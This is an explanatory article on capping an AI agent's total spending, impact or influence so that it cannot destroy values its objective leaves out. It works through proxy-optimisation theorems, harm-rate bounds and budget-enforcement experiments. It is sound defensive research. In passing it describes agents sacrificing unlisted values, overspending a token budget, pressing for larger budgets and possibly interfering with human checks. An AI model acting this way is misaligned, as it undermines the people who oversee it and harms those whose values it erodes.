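# Capping an AI agent's total resources and influence to protect values nobody listed

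## Why lists of protected values leave gaps, and what a total cap does instead

A total cap limits how much of something an AI agent may use in total, whatever the agent uses it for. The cap might apply to money, computing time, influence, or the amount of change the agent makes to the world. AI safety researchers are interested in such caps because nobody can list everything people value, and an agent pursuing an incomplete goal tends to sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out.

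For example, the designers of a social platform might build its software to rank posts and videos in a way that raises advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. They might leave out the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure, while revenue is easy. Because users have limited attention and the page has limited room, raising revenue past some point means giving something else up. Diversity and well-being are the easiest things to give up, since losing them doesn't lower the software's score.

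### The model and its first theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) builds a general model around this example. It describes the state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, or feature that people value. True utility rises with every attribute. The agent, however, receives a proxy objective, a goal that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The rest are unlisted attributes, which neither the goal nor any explicit rule covers. The model also assumes that each attribute has a floor, or lowest possible value, and that the attributes compete because a feasibility limit rules out states in which all of them are high at once.

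In the recommender, L is 4 and J is 2, true utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the feasibility limit requires their squares to add up to no more than 100. Suppose, for illustration, that all the floors are zero and that the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. True utility is then 18, and the proxy, revenue plus engagement, is 6. Optimisation may help at first. If the software moves all four attributes to 5, true utility reaches 20, the most the limit permits. But the proxy is then only 10, and it can rise to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. At that point true utility is also about 14.1, lower than at the start. In their own simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and every pair ended in a net loss.

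Their Theorem 1 generalises the last step. If the proxy rises continuously with each attribute it covers, and optimisation converges on a final state, then every unlisted attribute is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose an unlisted attribute were still above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly, which would create slack under the feasibility limit, and use that slack to raise a listed attribute. That would increase the proxy score, so the supposed final state could not have been the proxy's maximum.

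This argument holds even if the agent is not hostile and makes no mistakes. It also applies no matter which attributes the designers left out, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to leave out only the unimportant ones.

The theorem is narrower than it may sound, though. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that it describes only the long run, with no word on how quickly the agent gets there, and that an attribute at its floor is not yet a harm. He gives a world with two attributes, happiness and beauty, and an agent that maximises happiness alone. The agent ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. Had the world started with 3 of each, that would be a loss, from 6 to 4.25. Had it started with 2 of each, it would be a small gain. To get from the theorem to a harm, Neth adds a premise that he calls Actual Balance: some unlisted attribute is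 above its floor today, and any feasible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. For community well-being, that is hard to deny. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem, on which the loss can grow without limit, but it needs sufficiently low floors and, as Neth observes, it excludes any utility function that has a worst possible value.)

### Why a longer list does not close the gap

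Naming the things an agent must leave alone protects only the things someone has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model, if the agent holds every unlisted attribute constant, then with a suitable proxy each gain in proxy score is an equal gain in true utility. But somebody has to tell the agent which attributes to hold constant, and these are the ones nobody listed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with a robot that must carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. The designers can penalize the robot for breaking vases, but they would then have to do the same for shorted electrical sockets, damaged walls and every other harmful side effect, which may not be feasible.

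Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives reasons to think that writing such lists more diligently won't be enough. If we divide the world into variables and mark the ones an agent must not disturb, the choice of variables and their exact boundaries depend on human values in all their complexity. Writing the list is therefore not much easier than writing the complete goal. The list also has no simple core. An agent would have to learn many separate facts about which effects are bad, and learning some of them would help little with the others. A general rule to disturb less, by contrast, might be a single idea that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training.

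Arbital's remaining objection is that a list of forbidden effects can become outdated as a system gains abilities. The list permits everything it does not name, and designers who write one for software that ranks posts will be thinking about the effects of ranking. If the system later gains the ability to write posts or negotiate with advertisers, the list will not cover what it can now do, and will fail when failure does the most harm.

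More recent theory supports this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents whose fixed objective rewards only outcomes. It sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains a prohibitively large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces something of value. Limiting capability is not quite the same as capping total resources and influence, but both rely on restricting how much the agent can affect, and neither requires a complete description of what people want.

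Even a complete list of values might not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant using a proxy that includes both attributes the owners care about, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Such a proxy can increase with both attributes and still score highest, among feasible outcomes, when the number of meals is at its maximum and customer satisfaction is zero. They prove only that such proxies exist, and say they have no estimate of how often training would produce one.

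Arbital cautions that the alternative, "have fewer side effects", may also lack a simple core. When an agent cures cancer, people notice that they feel better and the death rate falls. An agent told to minimise change might cancel out these effects by keeping the annual number of deaths where it was. Telling it which consequences to allow means separating acceptable effects from bad ones, and that boundary again depends on values. This problem is most serious for caps that try to measure change in general, and much less so for caps on money or computing, which can be measured directly.

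### Caps, penalties and saturating goals

A total cap works without a list of which attributes matter. The recommender has to alter the feed to lower diversity, well-being, or an attribute nobody has thought of. These losses all draw on the same allowance, so capping the total alteration limits their sum. Designers only need to believe that side effects are bad on average, which Amodei and colleagues argue is the case because the present state of things already reflects human preferences to some degree. However, the cap doesn't protect an attribute that the agent can ruin without using any of the capped quantity.

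People often confuse a total cap with two other tools. Let $R(a)$ be the task score of a plan $a$, and $Q(a)$ the amount of the capped quantity it uses.

- Under a hard cap, the agent maximises $R(a)$ among the plans with $Q(a) \le B$, where $B$ is the limit.
- Under a penalty, it maximises $R(a) - \lambda Q(a)$, where $\lambda$ is the price of each unit.
- With a saturating goal, it maximises $\min(R(a), R^*)$, so that nothing beyond the target $R^*$ earns any further score.

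Suppose the agent can choose between a modest plan, which scores 100 and uses 10 units, and a sweeping plan, which scores 1,500 and uses 1,000 units. A cap of 50 units rules out the sweeping plan. A penalty of 1 point per unit still allows it, and it wins by 500 to 90. If the designers double the penalty, the modest plan wins, but if circumstances later raise the sweeping plan's score to 3,000, the sweeping plan wins again. For a fixed set of plans, an engineer can often find a penalty that produces the same choice as a cap. But capable agents find new plans, and the penalty may be too low to rule those out.

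A saturating goal with a target of 100, by contrast, scores the two plans equally. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer the sweeping plan, but it has no reason to avoid it either, and a little uncertainty can tip the choice towards it. If the modest plan succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the sweeping one 99.9 per cent, the sweeping plan has the higher expected score. Arbital's illustration is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose brooms keep filling a cauldron that is already full, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full.

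A hard cap does not discourage resource use below the limit, so an agent allowed 50 units will use all 50 for the slightest gain, where a penalty would have kept it nearer to 10. But if the penalty is set too high, the agent may do nothing except minimise it, according to Arbital. Designers can use both a cap and a penalty.

The literature has not always distinguished penalties from caps. Amodei and colleagues offer a preference for small side effects, which is a penalty, and a limited "budget" of impact, which is a cap, as two ways of carrying out one idea. Arbital's *Limited AGI* distinguishes between restricting an agent's material and cognitive powers, penalising its impact, and building it so that it only ever tries to do a bounded amount. Limits also differ in how strict they are and how much they cover. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes treating style and helpfulness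 as soft preferences, and privacy, legality and consent as hard constraints that filter the available actions before any preference is considered. These constraints are as hard as a cap, but each covers only what it names. An impact penalty covers everything that registers as impact, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. A total cap is meant to apply as broadly as an impact penalty and to hold however large the reward is.

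### What people have proposed to cap

Proposals for what to cap fall into four groups. A spending cap limits what the agent consumes, such as money, energy, time, or the tokens (small pieces of text) that a language model processes. A cap on change to the world limits how far things may move from a baseline, which is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this work, describes Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of tracking this change through billions of coarse measurements. A cap on influence limits how much the agent may increase its power to get things done. One can measure that power by attainable utility, which is how well the agent could achieve various goals from its current position. A cap on departure from trusted behaviour limits how far the agent strays from what people already know to be safe. A quantilizer,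 for example, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the single best.

Most of these ideas go back to the low-impact proposals of the mid-2010s. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote about an impact budget and pointed to earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". In 2023, Naiff and Goel still found low impact easy to understand intuitively but hard to define formally.

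By 2026, budgets had also become a common engineering tool. *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports a test on fifty research topics in which three AI agents worked in sequence, each with its own allowance. The allowances could not add up to more than the total budget, and they never did. The agent doing the research was also limited to six web searches. In one trial, though, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it, so that limit stopped the agent only after it had overspent. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks its six-part budgets before any model runs. It verifies that the sub-budgets fit inside the original budget, so that under the stated assumptions no number of retries can push total consumption above it.

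*Agent Contracts* emphasises that its budgets reduced waste by eliminating runs in which agents used up resources and produced nothing useful. The protection the same budgets give to diversity, privacy or anything else nobody listed depends on the harm rate, which is the most value an agent can destroy with each token it is allowed.

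## How one cap can shield every competing attribute: the derivation and its assumptions

Suppose a platform lets its ranking software make at most 1,000 changes to the feed each day, and no single change can do more than $2 worth of harm, counting harm to everything people value. The software can then do at most $2,000 worth of harm in a day. The designers know this even if they don't know whether the harm would fall on diversity, well-being or something they never thought of.

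The general argument is just as short. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state of the world $s$, let $s_0$ be the state in which the agent starts, and let $Q(s)$ be the amount of the capped quantity that the agent uses to bring $s$ about. The harm rate $h$ is the smallest number for which

$$V(s_0) - V(s) \le h\,Q(s)$$

in every state the agent could reach. If the agent can use at most $B$ units, then $Q(s) \le B$, so the loss is at most $h \times B$.

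This argument does not use the proxy objective, so the bound is the same whichever attributes the designers listed. The bound holds even for an agent that ignores its proxy and tries to do damage.

One cap can cover many attributes because harming any of them uses the same allowance. Say the agent has 100 units, and each unit can destroy either 1 point of privacy or 3 points of clean air. The worst case is a loss of 300 points, which happens if the agent uses every unit to destroy clean air. If people also value a hundred other things, each with a harm rate below 3, the worst case is still 300, since a unit used on one attribute can't also be used on another. But if a single unit can damage several attributes at once, $h$ has to include all of that damage.

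### What the bound assumes

The bound has four premises: harm requires the capped quantity, the harm rate is finite, the measurement is right, and the cap holds.

The first premise implies that an agent that uses nothing does no damage. This is often a safe assumption, as in Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the company still has the grid that people run today. But the assumption fails for an agent that already runs a patient's ventilator, because doing nothing could kill the patient.

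The harm rate depends on where the agent starts. Suppose a cap limits how far a robot may push a vase along a table. If the vase starts a metre from the edge, the robot has to push it a metre to break it. If it starts a millimetre from the edge, the loss per millimetre is a thousand times as large, and the rate grows without limit as the starting point approaches the edge. Scarcity has a similar effect. If the value of an attribute is the square root of its amount, destroying all of it loses 0.1 points per unit when there are 100 units, but 1 point per unit when there is only one.

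To calculate the bound, designers also need an estimate of $h$ that is not too low and that covers the attributes they never listed. A total cap therefore replaces many judgements about what matters with one judgement about how much harm a unit could do. Amodei and colleagues' argument that side effects are bad on average is a reason to want a cap, but it cannot be used to estimate $h$, because the bound depends on the worst case rather than the average.

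Measurement errors directly affect the bound. If the meter records only half of what the agent uses, the agent can use $2B$ and the possible loss doubles. The possible loss also rises if the agent exceeds its budget. In the *Agent Contracts* trial that ran over its token budget, the possible loss was 40 per cent higher than the budget implied.

Stopping the agent before it exceeds its cap is safer, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this when AI agents delegate work to one another. Each resource gets a "blast radius", a rating between 0 and 1 of how much damage someone could do with it. The system keeps a running total and updates it before each action. An agent may use a resource only if adding that resource's blast radius keeps the total within a set ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.6 and the total is 0.35, the agent can use a resource rated 0.2 but not one rated 0.3. An agent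 that receives delegated work inherits its parent's total, so delegating doesn't reset the count. If an attacker takes over an agent down the chain, the resources available to that agent and its remaining allowance limit the damage.

This design caps estimated harm directly, whereas a cap on money or tokens needs a separate harm rate to convert spending into estimated harm. That makes the bound easy to interpret, but someone has to rate every resource, and a rating that misses a way to do damage will be too low. The designers have replaced a list of values with a list of resources, which they can at least write down.

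### The bound at work on four attributes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, A is revenue, B is engagement, C is diversity and D is well-being. Value is still the sum of the four, and their squares can still total at most 100. They imagine that the platform starts with high diversity and well-being but give no figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. The platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where value is 16, and each attribute has a floor of 0 as before. The proxy is A + B.

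The squares already total 100 at the start, so the agent can raise A and B only by lowering C and D. The cap here limits the straight-line distance between the starting and final states, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all four attributes.

| Cap on distance | Final state (A, B, C, D) | Proxy | Value | Guaranteed worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0 |
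| 3 | (3.03, 3.03, 6.39, 6.39) | 6.06 | 18.84 | 6 |
| 6.32 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 12.65 |
| 10 | (6.56, 6.56, 2.63, 2.63) | 13.12 | 18.39 | 20 |
| 12 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| None | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | None from a cap |

The agent keeps lowering C and D to raise A and B. At first this helps, because A and B are scarce and a small drop in C and D frees enough room for a large rise in the other two. The trades stop helping at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state the limit permits, and each one after that loses more value than it adds. Any cap below 12 leaves people better off than they were at the start, and a cap of 6.32 is ideal. The designers could not know that figure unless they already knew the full value function.

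The loss can be at most twice the distance. Lowering all four attributes equally destroys the most value for a given distance. At a distance of 2, each can fall by 1, which takes the world to (0, 0, 6, 6) and loses 4 points. The agent in the table is trying to raise A + B, so it does nothing like this, but the bound would hold even if it did. Beyond a distance of 8, the bound is useless to the designers because it exceeds the 16 points there are to lose.

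The factor of 2 comes from the way straight-line distance combines changes, so it would grow with the number of attributes, reaching 1,000 for a million attributes of equal weight. If the cap instead limited the sum of the absolute changes, the factor would be 1 for any number of attributes. That is a reason to cap the sum when the list of values to protect is long and unknown.

The bound limits the total loss, but it doesn't protect any particular attribute. Suppose the designers had chosen C + D as the proxy. From the same starting state, the agent would push A and B to zero and raise C and D to 7.07. This is a move of only about 1.42, so a cap of 3 would not restrict it. Value would fall by 1.86, well within the guaranteed limit of 6, but the platform would have no revenue or engagement.

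The result is much worse if one unlisted attribute matters far more than the others. If well-being counts 50 times as much per unit, the starting value is 359 and the worst loss is about 50 times the distance, or 150 for a cap of 3. The agent's proxy is still A + B, so it still goes to (3.03, 3.03, 6.39, 6.39), but value now falls by about 27 instead of rising by nearly 3. To guarantee a loss of no more than 6, as before, the designers would have to lower the cap to about 0.12, and the agent could then raise A and B only from 1 to about 1.08. Some attributes have harm rates so high that no useful cap would protect them.

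The example also assumes that designers can measure all four attributes, including well-being, because they need all four to cap the total distance. In practice, designers would cap a stand-in such as money. If moving the world by one unit of distance always costs at least 10 dollars, a budget of 30 dollars keeps the distance to at most 3 and the loss to at most 6. But if the agent finds a way to move the world one unit for 1 dollar, the same budget permits a distance of 30, and the cap no longer protects anything.

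### Freezing, switching off and slowing down

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove several results about restricted agents that help show what a cap can and can't achieve, but they do not prove the $h \times B$ bound.

The result mentioned earlier, about an agent that holds every unlisted attribute constant, is the paper's Proposition 2. It requires the proxy to be the true utility function with the unlisted attributes fixed at their starting values. Freezing those attributes is stronger than a total cap, which lets C and D fall as long as the overall change stays small. It can also be far more restrictive, as in the example above, where the agent couldn't do anything because fixing C and D at 7 would leave no room to raise A and B. If the platform had started at (1, 1, 6, 6), which leaves some room, the agent could have raised A and B to about 3.74 each, increasing value from 14 to 19.48.

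In the next results, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either switches the agent off, leaves its proxy alone or gives it a new one. By Proposition 3, if the person wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, the best choice is to switch the agent off immediately. The proof uses an agent that raises a listed attribute extremely slowly while lowering an unlisted one extremely fast. This agent is doing what it was built to do, because its proxy is rising, but it can cause a net loss in any interval, however short.

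A cap limits how large that loss can be, but it doesn't overturn the result. The worst case is still a loss of up to $h \times B$ with any positive cap and no loss with a cap of zero, so someone who cared only about the worst case would always choose zero. The bound is the most that people could lose by using the agent, and they need a separate reason to expect a gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supply such a reason by assuming that the agent wastes nothing. Formally, the agent never ends up in a state if another feasible state would score at least as well on the proxy, change no attribute more, and change at least one attribute less. The agent may still lower diversity, but only to raise revenue or engagement.

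This assumption matters because a wasteful agent can obey the cap and still reduce value. Suppose that in the four-attribute example such an agent moves from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (1.1, 1.1, 5, 5). Its proxy rises from 2 to 2.2 and it moves a distance of 2.83, within a cap of 3, but value falls from 16 to 12.2. An agent that wasted nothing could make the same proxy gain by lowering C and D only to about 6.98, and value would rise to 16.17.

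A tight cap gives the agent some incentive to avoid waste, and a perfect maximiser would avoid it entirely, because it could use the wasted distance to raise A and B further. But real agents are not perfect maximisers, and many side effects are pure waste. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room gains almost nothing by doing so.

With the no-waste assumption in place, Theorem 3 guarantees a gain close to the starting state, provided that the proxy covers the right attributes. These are the ones with the highest "sensitivity", which is the utility gained from raising an attribute a little, divided by how much of the feasibility limit that uses up:

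$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $U$ is true utility, $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$, and $C$ is the function that sets the feasibility limit. In the example, sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, which starts at 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D. An agent that wastes nothing shifts room under the limit from attributes where it adds little value to attributes where it adds more, so total value must rise. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and value is no longer guaranteed to rise.

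Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure. At each check, the person identifies the attributes that are now most sensitive and builds a new proxy from them. Let $\delta$ be the time between checks and $\varepsilon$ the agent's maximum speed, measured as the total rate of change across all attributes. The agent can move at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between checks. If every state within that distance lies in the region that Theorem 3 covers, each round makes things better.

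The product $\varepsilon\delta$ caps the total change between one check and the next. In the example, A and B stay scarcer than C and D at every point within about 4.24 units of the start. An agent that people check every six days could therefore move at up to 0.7 units a day, and as long as it wasted nothing, any rise in its proxy would be a real gain. If people checked every twelve days, they would have to halve that speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the procedure also needs an agent that doesn't interfere with the checks.

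Neth raises a serious objection to correcting the proxy this way. To know which attributes are most sensitive, people must be able to measure every attribute and how much each contributes to true utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth is criticizing a version in which the agent trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this version converges on the best possible state. But the objection applies equally to Proposition 4.

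He suggests a more modest policy of letting the agent optimise until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping it and looking for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether value is going up or down, but even that can be hard, since the damage might show up late or have some other cause. A cap suits this policy because it limits how much the agent can destroy before anyone notices. If people always notice within a week, and the agent can use at most $B$ units a week, they lose at most $h \times B$ before they can act.

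### When the goal covers everything

The results so far concern goals that leave something out. Cross and colleagues also work out how much damage a proxy can do if it covers every attribute but weighs them wrongly. Such a proxy can drive value down to a given level exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, has that value or less.

In the four-attribute example, the worst state on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the others at 0, and is worth 10. So there is a proxy that includes all four attributes and still lowers value from 16 to 10. Less extreme weights can also cause a loss. If the proxy counts A and B ten times as heavily as C and D, the agent ends at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where value is 15.48. With a cap of 3, it would stop at (3.03, 3.03, 6.39, 6.39), where the agent with the A + B proxy stopped, and value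 would be 18.84. A cap can make up for bad weights as well as missing attributes because the bound doesn't depend on the proxy's weights or on which attributes it includes.

They also prove a result that is more worrying for anyone who hopes to test a proxy thoroughly enough to trust it. In a world with continuously varying states, a proxy can match human values to within any chosen tolerance across almost everything the designers sample and still peak at the worst possible state. They construct such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the value function at that state. A weak agent might never find the spike, but a strong enough one would go straight to it.

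Their simple example of a railway junction shows what a cap would add. An agent controls two switches, one for each of two trains. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because they then crash. The agent's proxy matches these ratings in the first three cases but gives the crash a 1, so an unconstrained agent crashes the trains.

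Suppose the operators let the agent change only one switch. If both switches are set to straight, it cannot cause the crash, and either change would lower its score, so it leaves the trains alone. But if the second train is already set to turn, one change is enough to cause the crash and lose 0.7. Whether the same cap prevents the crash therefore depends on the starting state.

Cross and colleagues concede that the spiked proxy is not particularly natural. They still take their results as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises, for example with quantilizers, and not to rely on training alone. The case for a cap holds even if bad proxies are rare, provided that people can't rule them out and that the value lost to the cap is less than the harm it might prevent.

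### Whether one number can measure harm

The harm bound treats value as a single number, and there are reasons to doubt that it is one. Some of the doubts that Neth raises about the original model are no threat to the bound. The theorem about unlimited losses, for instance, does not cover his example of a value function that runs from 0 to 1:

$$V(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ might be happiness and beauty. Maximising happiness alone still leads to a worse state than balancing the two. The harm bound does apply, because the function never falls by more than a quarter of a point for each one-unit fall in $x + y$.

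However, his preferred conditions expose a weakness. The harm bound requires people to say how much better one state is than another, but Actual Balance, his premise that some unlisted attribute is too important to lose, requires only that they can rank states from better to worse. Multiplying every value by ten doesn't affect the argument, because the harm rate and the loss people are willing to accept both increase tenfold. But if people have only a ranking, someone could stretch the scale in one place and squeeze it in another, turning a small loss into a huge one without changing what people prefer, so $h$ has no definite size.

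The finance paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises a more practical version of this problem. Banks hold capital against losses, and a dollar of capital can offset a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. The paper argues that AI agents have no equivalent, because their harms have no common unit and the safeguards against them can't substitute for one another. Spare capacity for human review, for example, can't make an irreversible action reversible.

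A total cap can work without a common unit of harm. Designers can give each kind of harm its own unit and harm rate, then calculate a separate bound for each from the same $B$. An agent limited to 1,000 messages might be able to expose at most 1,000 private records or waste at most 50 hours of other people's time. Designers don't have to decide how many hours a record is worth, but they do have to think of each kind of harm to calculate its bound.

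The paper's other argument is harder to answer. Capital reserves work because money can replace lost money, but some of the harm an agent can do is permanent. No reserve or later repair is enough for such harm, it argues, so the system has to make the catastrophic action impossible in advance. A cap that stops the agent before it acts does work in advance. But if people will accept no permanent harm of some kind, and even one unit of the capped quantity could cause it, the cap has to be zero. If the agent is to do anything at all, it will then need a separate barrier against that particular action.

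## Caps on what the agent spends: money, computing, energy and time

Spending is the easiest total to cap because the companies that sell computing power and AI models already measure it for billing. To cap it, designers choose the units, meter what the agent uses, show the agent how much it has left, and stop it at the limit. The cap limits harm even if the agent knows nothing about its budget.

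### Choosing the units

In *Agent Contracts*, Qing Ye and Jing Tan give each resource its own limit. A contract might allow an agent 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software, 10 rounds of work and 5 dollars of spending, along with a deadline. If $c_i$ is how much of resource $i$ the agent has used and $b_i$ is the limit, the run ends as soon as

$$c_i \ge b_i \quad \text{for any } i.$$

An agent that has used all 50 of its allowed calls must stop even if it has 40,000 tokens left. A monitor can also track whichever resource is closest to its limit. If the agent has used 60 per cent of its tokens and 90 per cent of its calls, the monitor shows 90 per cent, and the system can warn the agent.

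How much protection these limits give depends on which resources the agent needs to do harm. Suppose the agent can affect other people only by calling outside software, and a single call can do at most 20 dollars' worth of harm. A limit of fifty calls then caps the harm at 1,000 dollars, even if the token limit is far too generous. More generally, if a resource has a harm rate $h_i$ that covers every kind of harm, a limit of $b_i$ caps the loss at $h_i b_i$. If several resources have such rates, the smallest product is the bound. But if the agent can do one kind of harm with calls and another with money, neither rate covers both, and the designers have to add the products together.

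Some units are therefore better to cap than others. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens it generates, from its external budget, the money, time and stock that its actions commit. Reasoning affects the outside world only when the agent acts on it, so the harm per token depends on what the agent can do next. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits web searches and page visits instead of tokens, partly because the number of tokens a long task will need is hard to predict. That paper is about performance, but designers may also find it easier to estimate the harm a tool call could do than the harm a token could do.

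*Position* (2025) proposes, for safety reasons, regulating AI agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out on their own. People can measure this length without observing the state of the environment. But a simple count gives reading a file the same weight as wiring money, so designers who used it in the harm bound would have to assume that every action could be as harmful as the worst one.

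A time limit needs a speed limit to go with it, because an agent that acts once a minute can take 60 actions in an hour, while one that acts ten times a second can take 36,000. A cap on money needs to count everything the agent spends, without subtracting what it earns. Otherwise, an agent with a budget of $1,000 could spend $100, earn back $95, and repeat this about 180 times, spending about $18,000 in all.

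### Metering and stopping

Ye and Tan point out that the number of tokens a model call uses is usually known only after the call ends. A monitor can therefore block the next call, but it can't keep the current one within the budget. If a single call can use up to $m$ units, an agent with a budget of $B$ can use nearly $B + m$, and the possible loss rises to almost $h(B + m)$.

Software can instead check the budget before each call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that makes a high estimate of the call's cost, then reserves that amount or refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. Any unused amount returns to the budget. When the limit was tight enough to matter, all 30 runs without this check overspent, and none of the 30 runs with it did. For a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimates worked just as well. Khan's more elaborate version prevents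 programming mistakes when several agents share a budget.

These estimates have to err on the high side, and by default Khan's software sets aside four to six times what calls actually cost. An agent with $1 left might be unable to make a call that would have cost 30 cents. The guarantee depends on the model provider reporting usage accurately, and it doesn't cover reasoning models, which can generate hidden tokens beyond the usual output limit. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

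Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, warns that an agent may already have done something irreversible by the time it reaches a limit. The harm bound allows for this, because it covers everything the agent could do with its $B$ units. But designers worried about irreversible harm should set a small budget rather than count on intervening halfway through a large one.

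Foster also argues that agents should reason about their budgets and be able to negotiate for more when a goal is valuable enough. This would help them finish useful work but weaken the cap. If an agent can get a larger budget by promising a large enough benefit, the cap begins to work like a penalty. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) describes an arrangement for Anthropic's agents in which a session pauses at a spending limit that the user can raise, lower or remove. Such a cap is less firm the more readily the user agrees to raise it.

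### What the limits did in tests

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems published after the model's training data ended. One agent wrote Python code, and another ran it against test cases and approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the agents could see how much they had used. Without a contract, they had no token limit and could continue for up to six rounds.

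With the contract, average use fell by 90 per cent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The variance was 525 times lower, as the standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200. Since a run can't use fewer than zero tokens, a standard deviation of 73,000 around an average of 35,000 suggests that a few runs without contracts were extremely long. The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

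The token limit probably had little to do with the savings, because agents with a contract used on average only 3,461 of their 50,000 tokens, or 7 per cent. They also had half as many rounds and could see their balance, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The harm bound depends on the limit rather than on average use, and a designer who wanted a stronger guarantee could probably have set the limit much lower without interrupting many runs.

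A single bad run can also produce a large variance ratio. In the fifty-topic research test described earlier, the quality of the work varied 26.7 times less with contracts, but only 1.4 times less once Ye and Tan left out one failed run. Such failures can happen when an agent gets stuck evaluating its own work and never submits anything, as one agent without a contract did in a further test with 24 crisis communication tasks. In that test, agents with contracts used 23 per cent fewer tokens and did work of similar quality.

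Their last experiment tested how a model's score on 50 logic puzzles changed with more reasoning and time. The model solved 70 per cent with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76 per cent with low reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86 per cent with medium reasoning and 90 seconds. In the fastest setting, 13 of the 50 runs reached the time limit. If those runs all counted as failures, they make up most of the 15 puzzles the model failed to solve, so the deadline may have mattered more than the lack of extended reasoning.

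### Telling an agent its budget

Showing an agent its balance can lead it to spend more. Liu and colleagues built a "Budget Tracker", which shows an agent how many calls it has used and how many it has left after each tool response. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require searching the web. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3 to 12.8 per cent, but it also raised the average number of searches from 7.9 to 8.5 and the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents a question. The tracker would be expected to increase spending, because it encouraged the agent to make the best use of its resources. The agent did as well as one with a limit of 100 calls and no tracker, at 31 per cent lower cost. The tracker helps an agent get more out of its budget, but a limit is still needed to restrain it.

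Agents are also poor at estimating the resources they will need. Lin and colleagues recorded five leading models working on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. At each step, the researchers asked the model to give a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible. All five underestimated more often than they overestimated on all four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still tended to predict that success was possible after using 60 per cent of the budget, and generally declared the task impossible only in the last 20 per cent. Stopping when a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

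In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) report that training helps agents stay within a budget. They worked with two small models that saw their total and remaining budgets at every turn. Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers compared several penalties for overspending. One subtracts up to 1 point. Since a success is worth 1 point, an overspending success never scores below a failure that stays within the budget. Another gives every overspending run a score of −1, so a failure within the budget scores higher than a success that exceeds it. This harsher rule generally produced the best compliance, though it sometimes reduced the number of successes within budget.

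No method kept the agents within every budget in every setting, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff. They also caution against judging an agent by its record under a cutoff, because if the system stops every training run at the limit, the agent will never overspend in training, whether or not it has learned to stop on its own.

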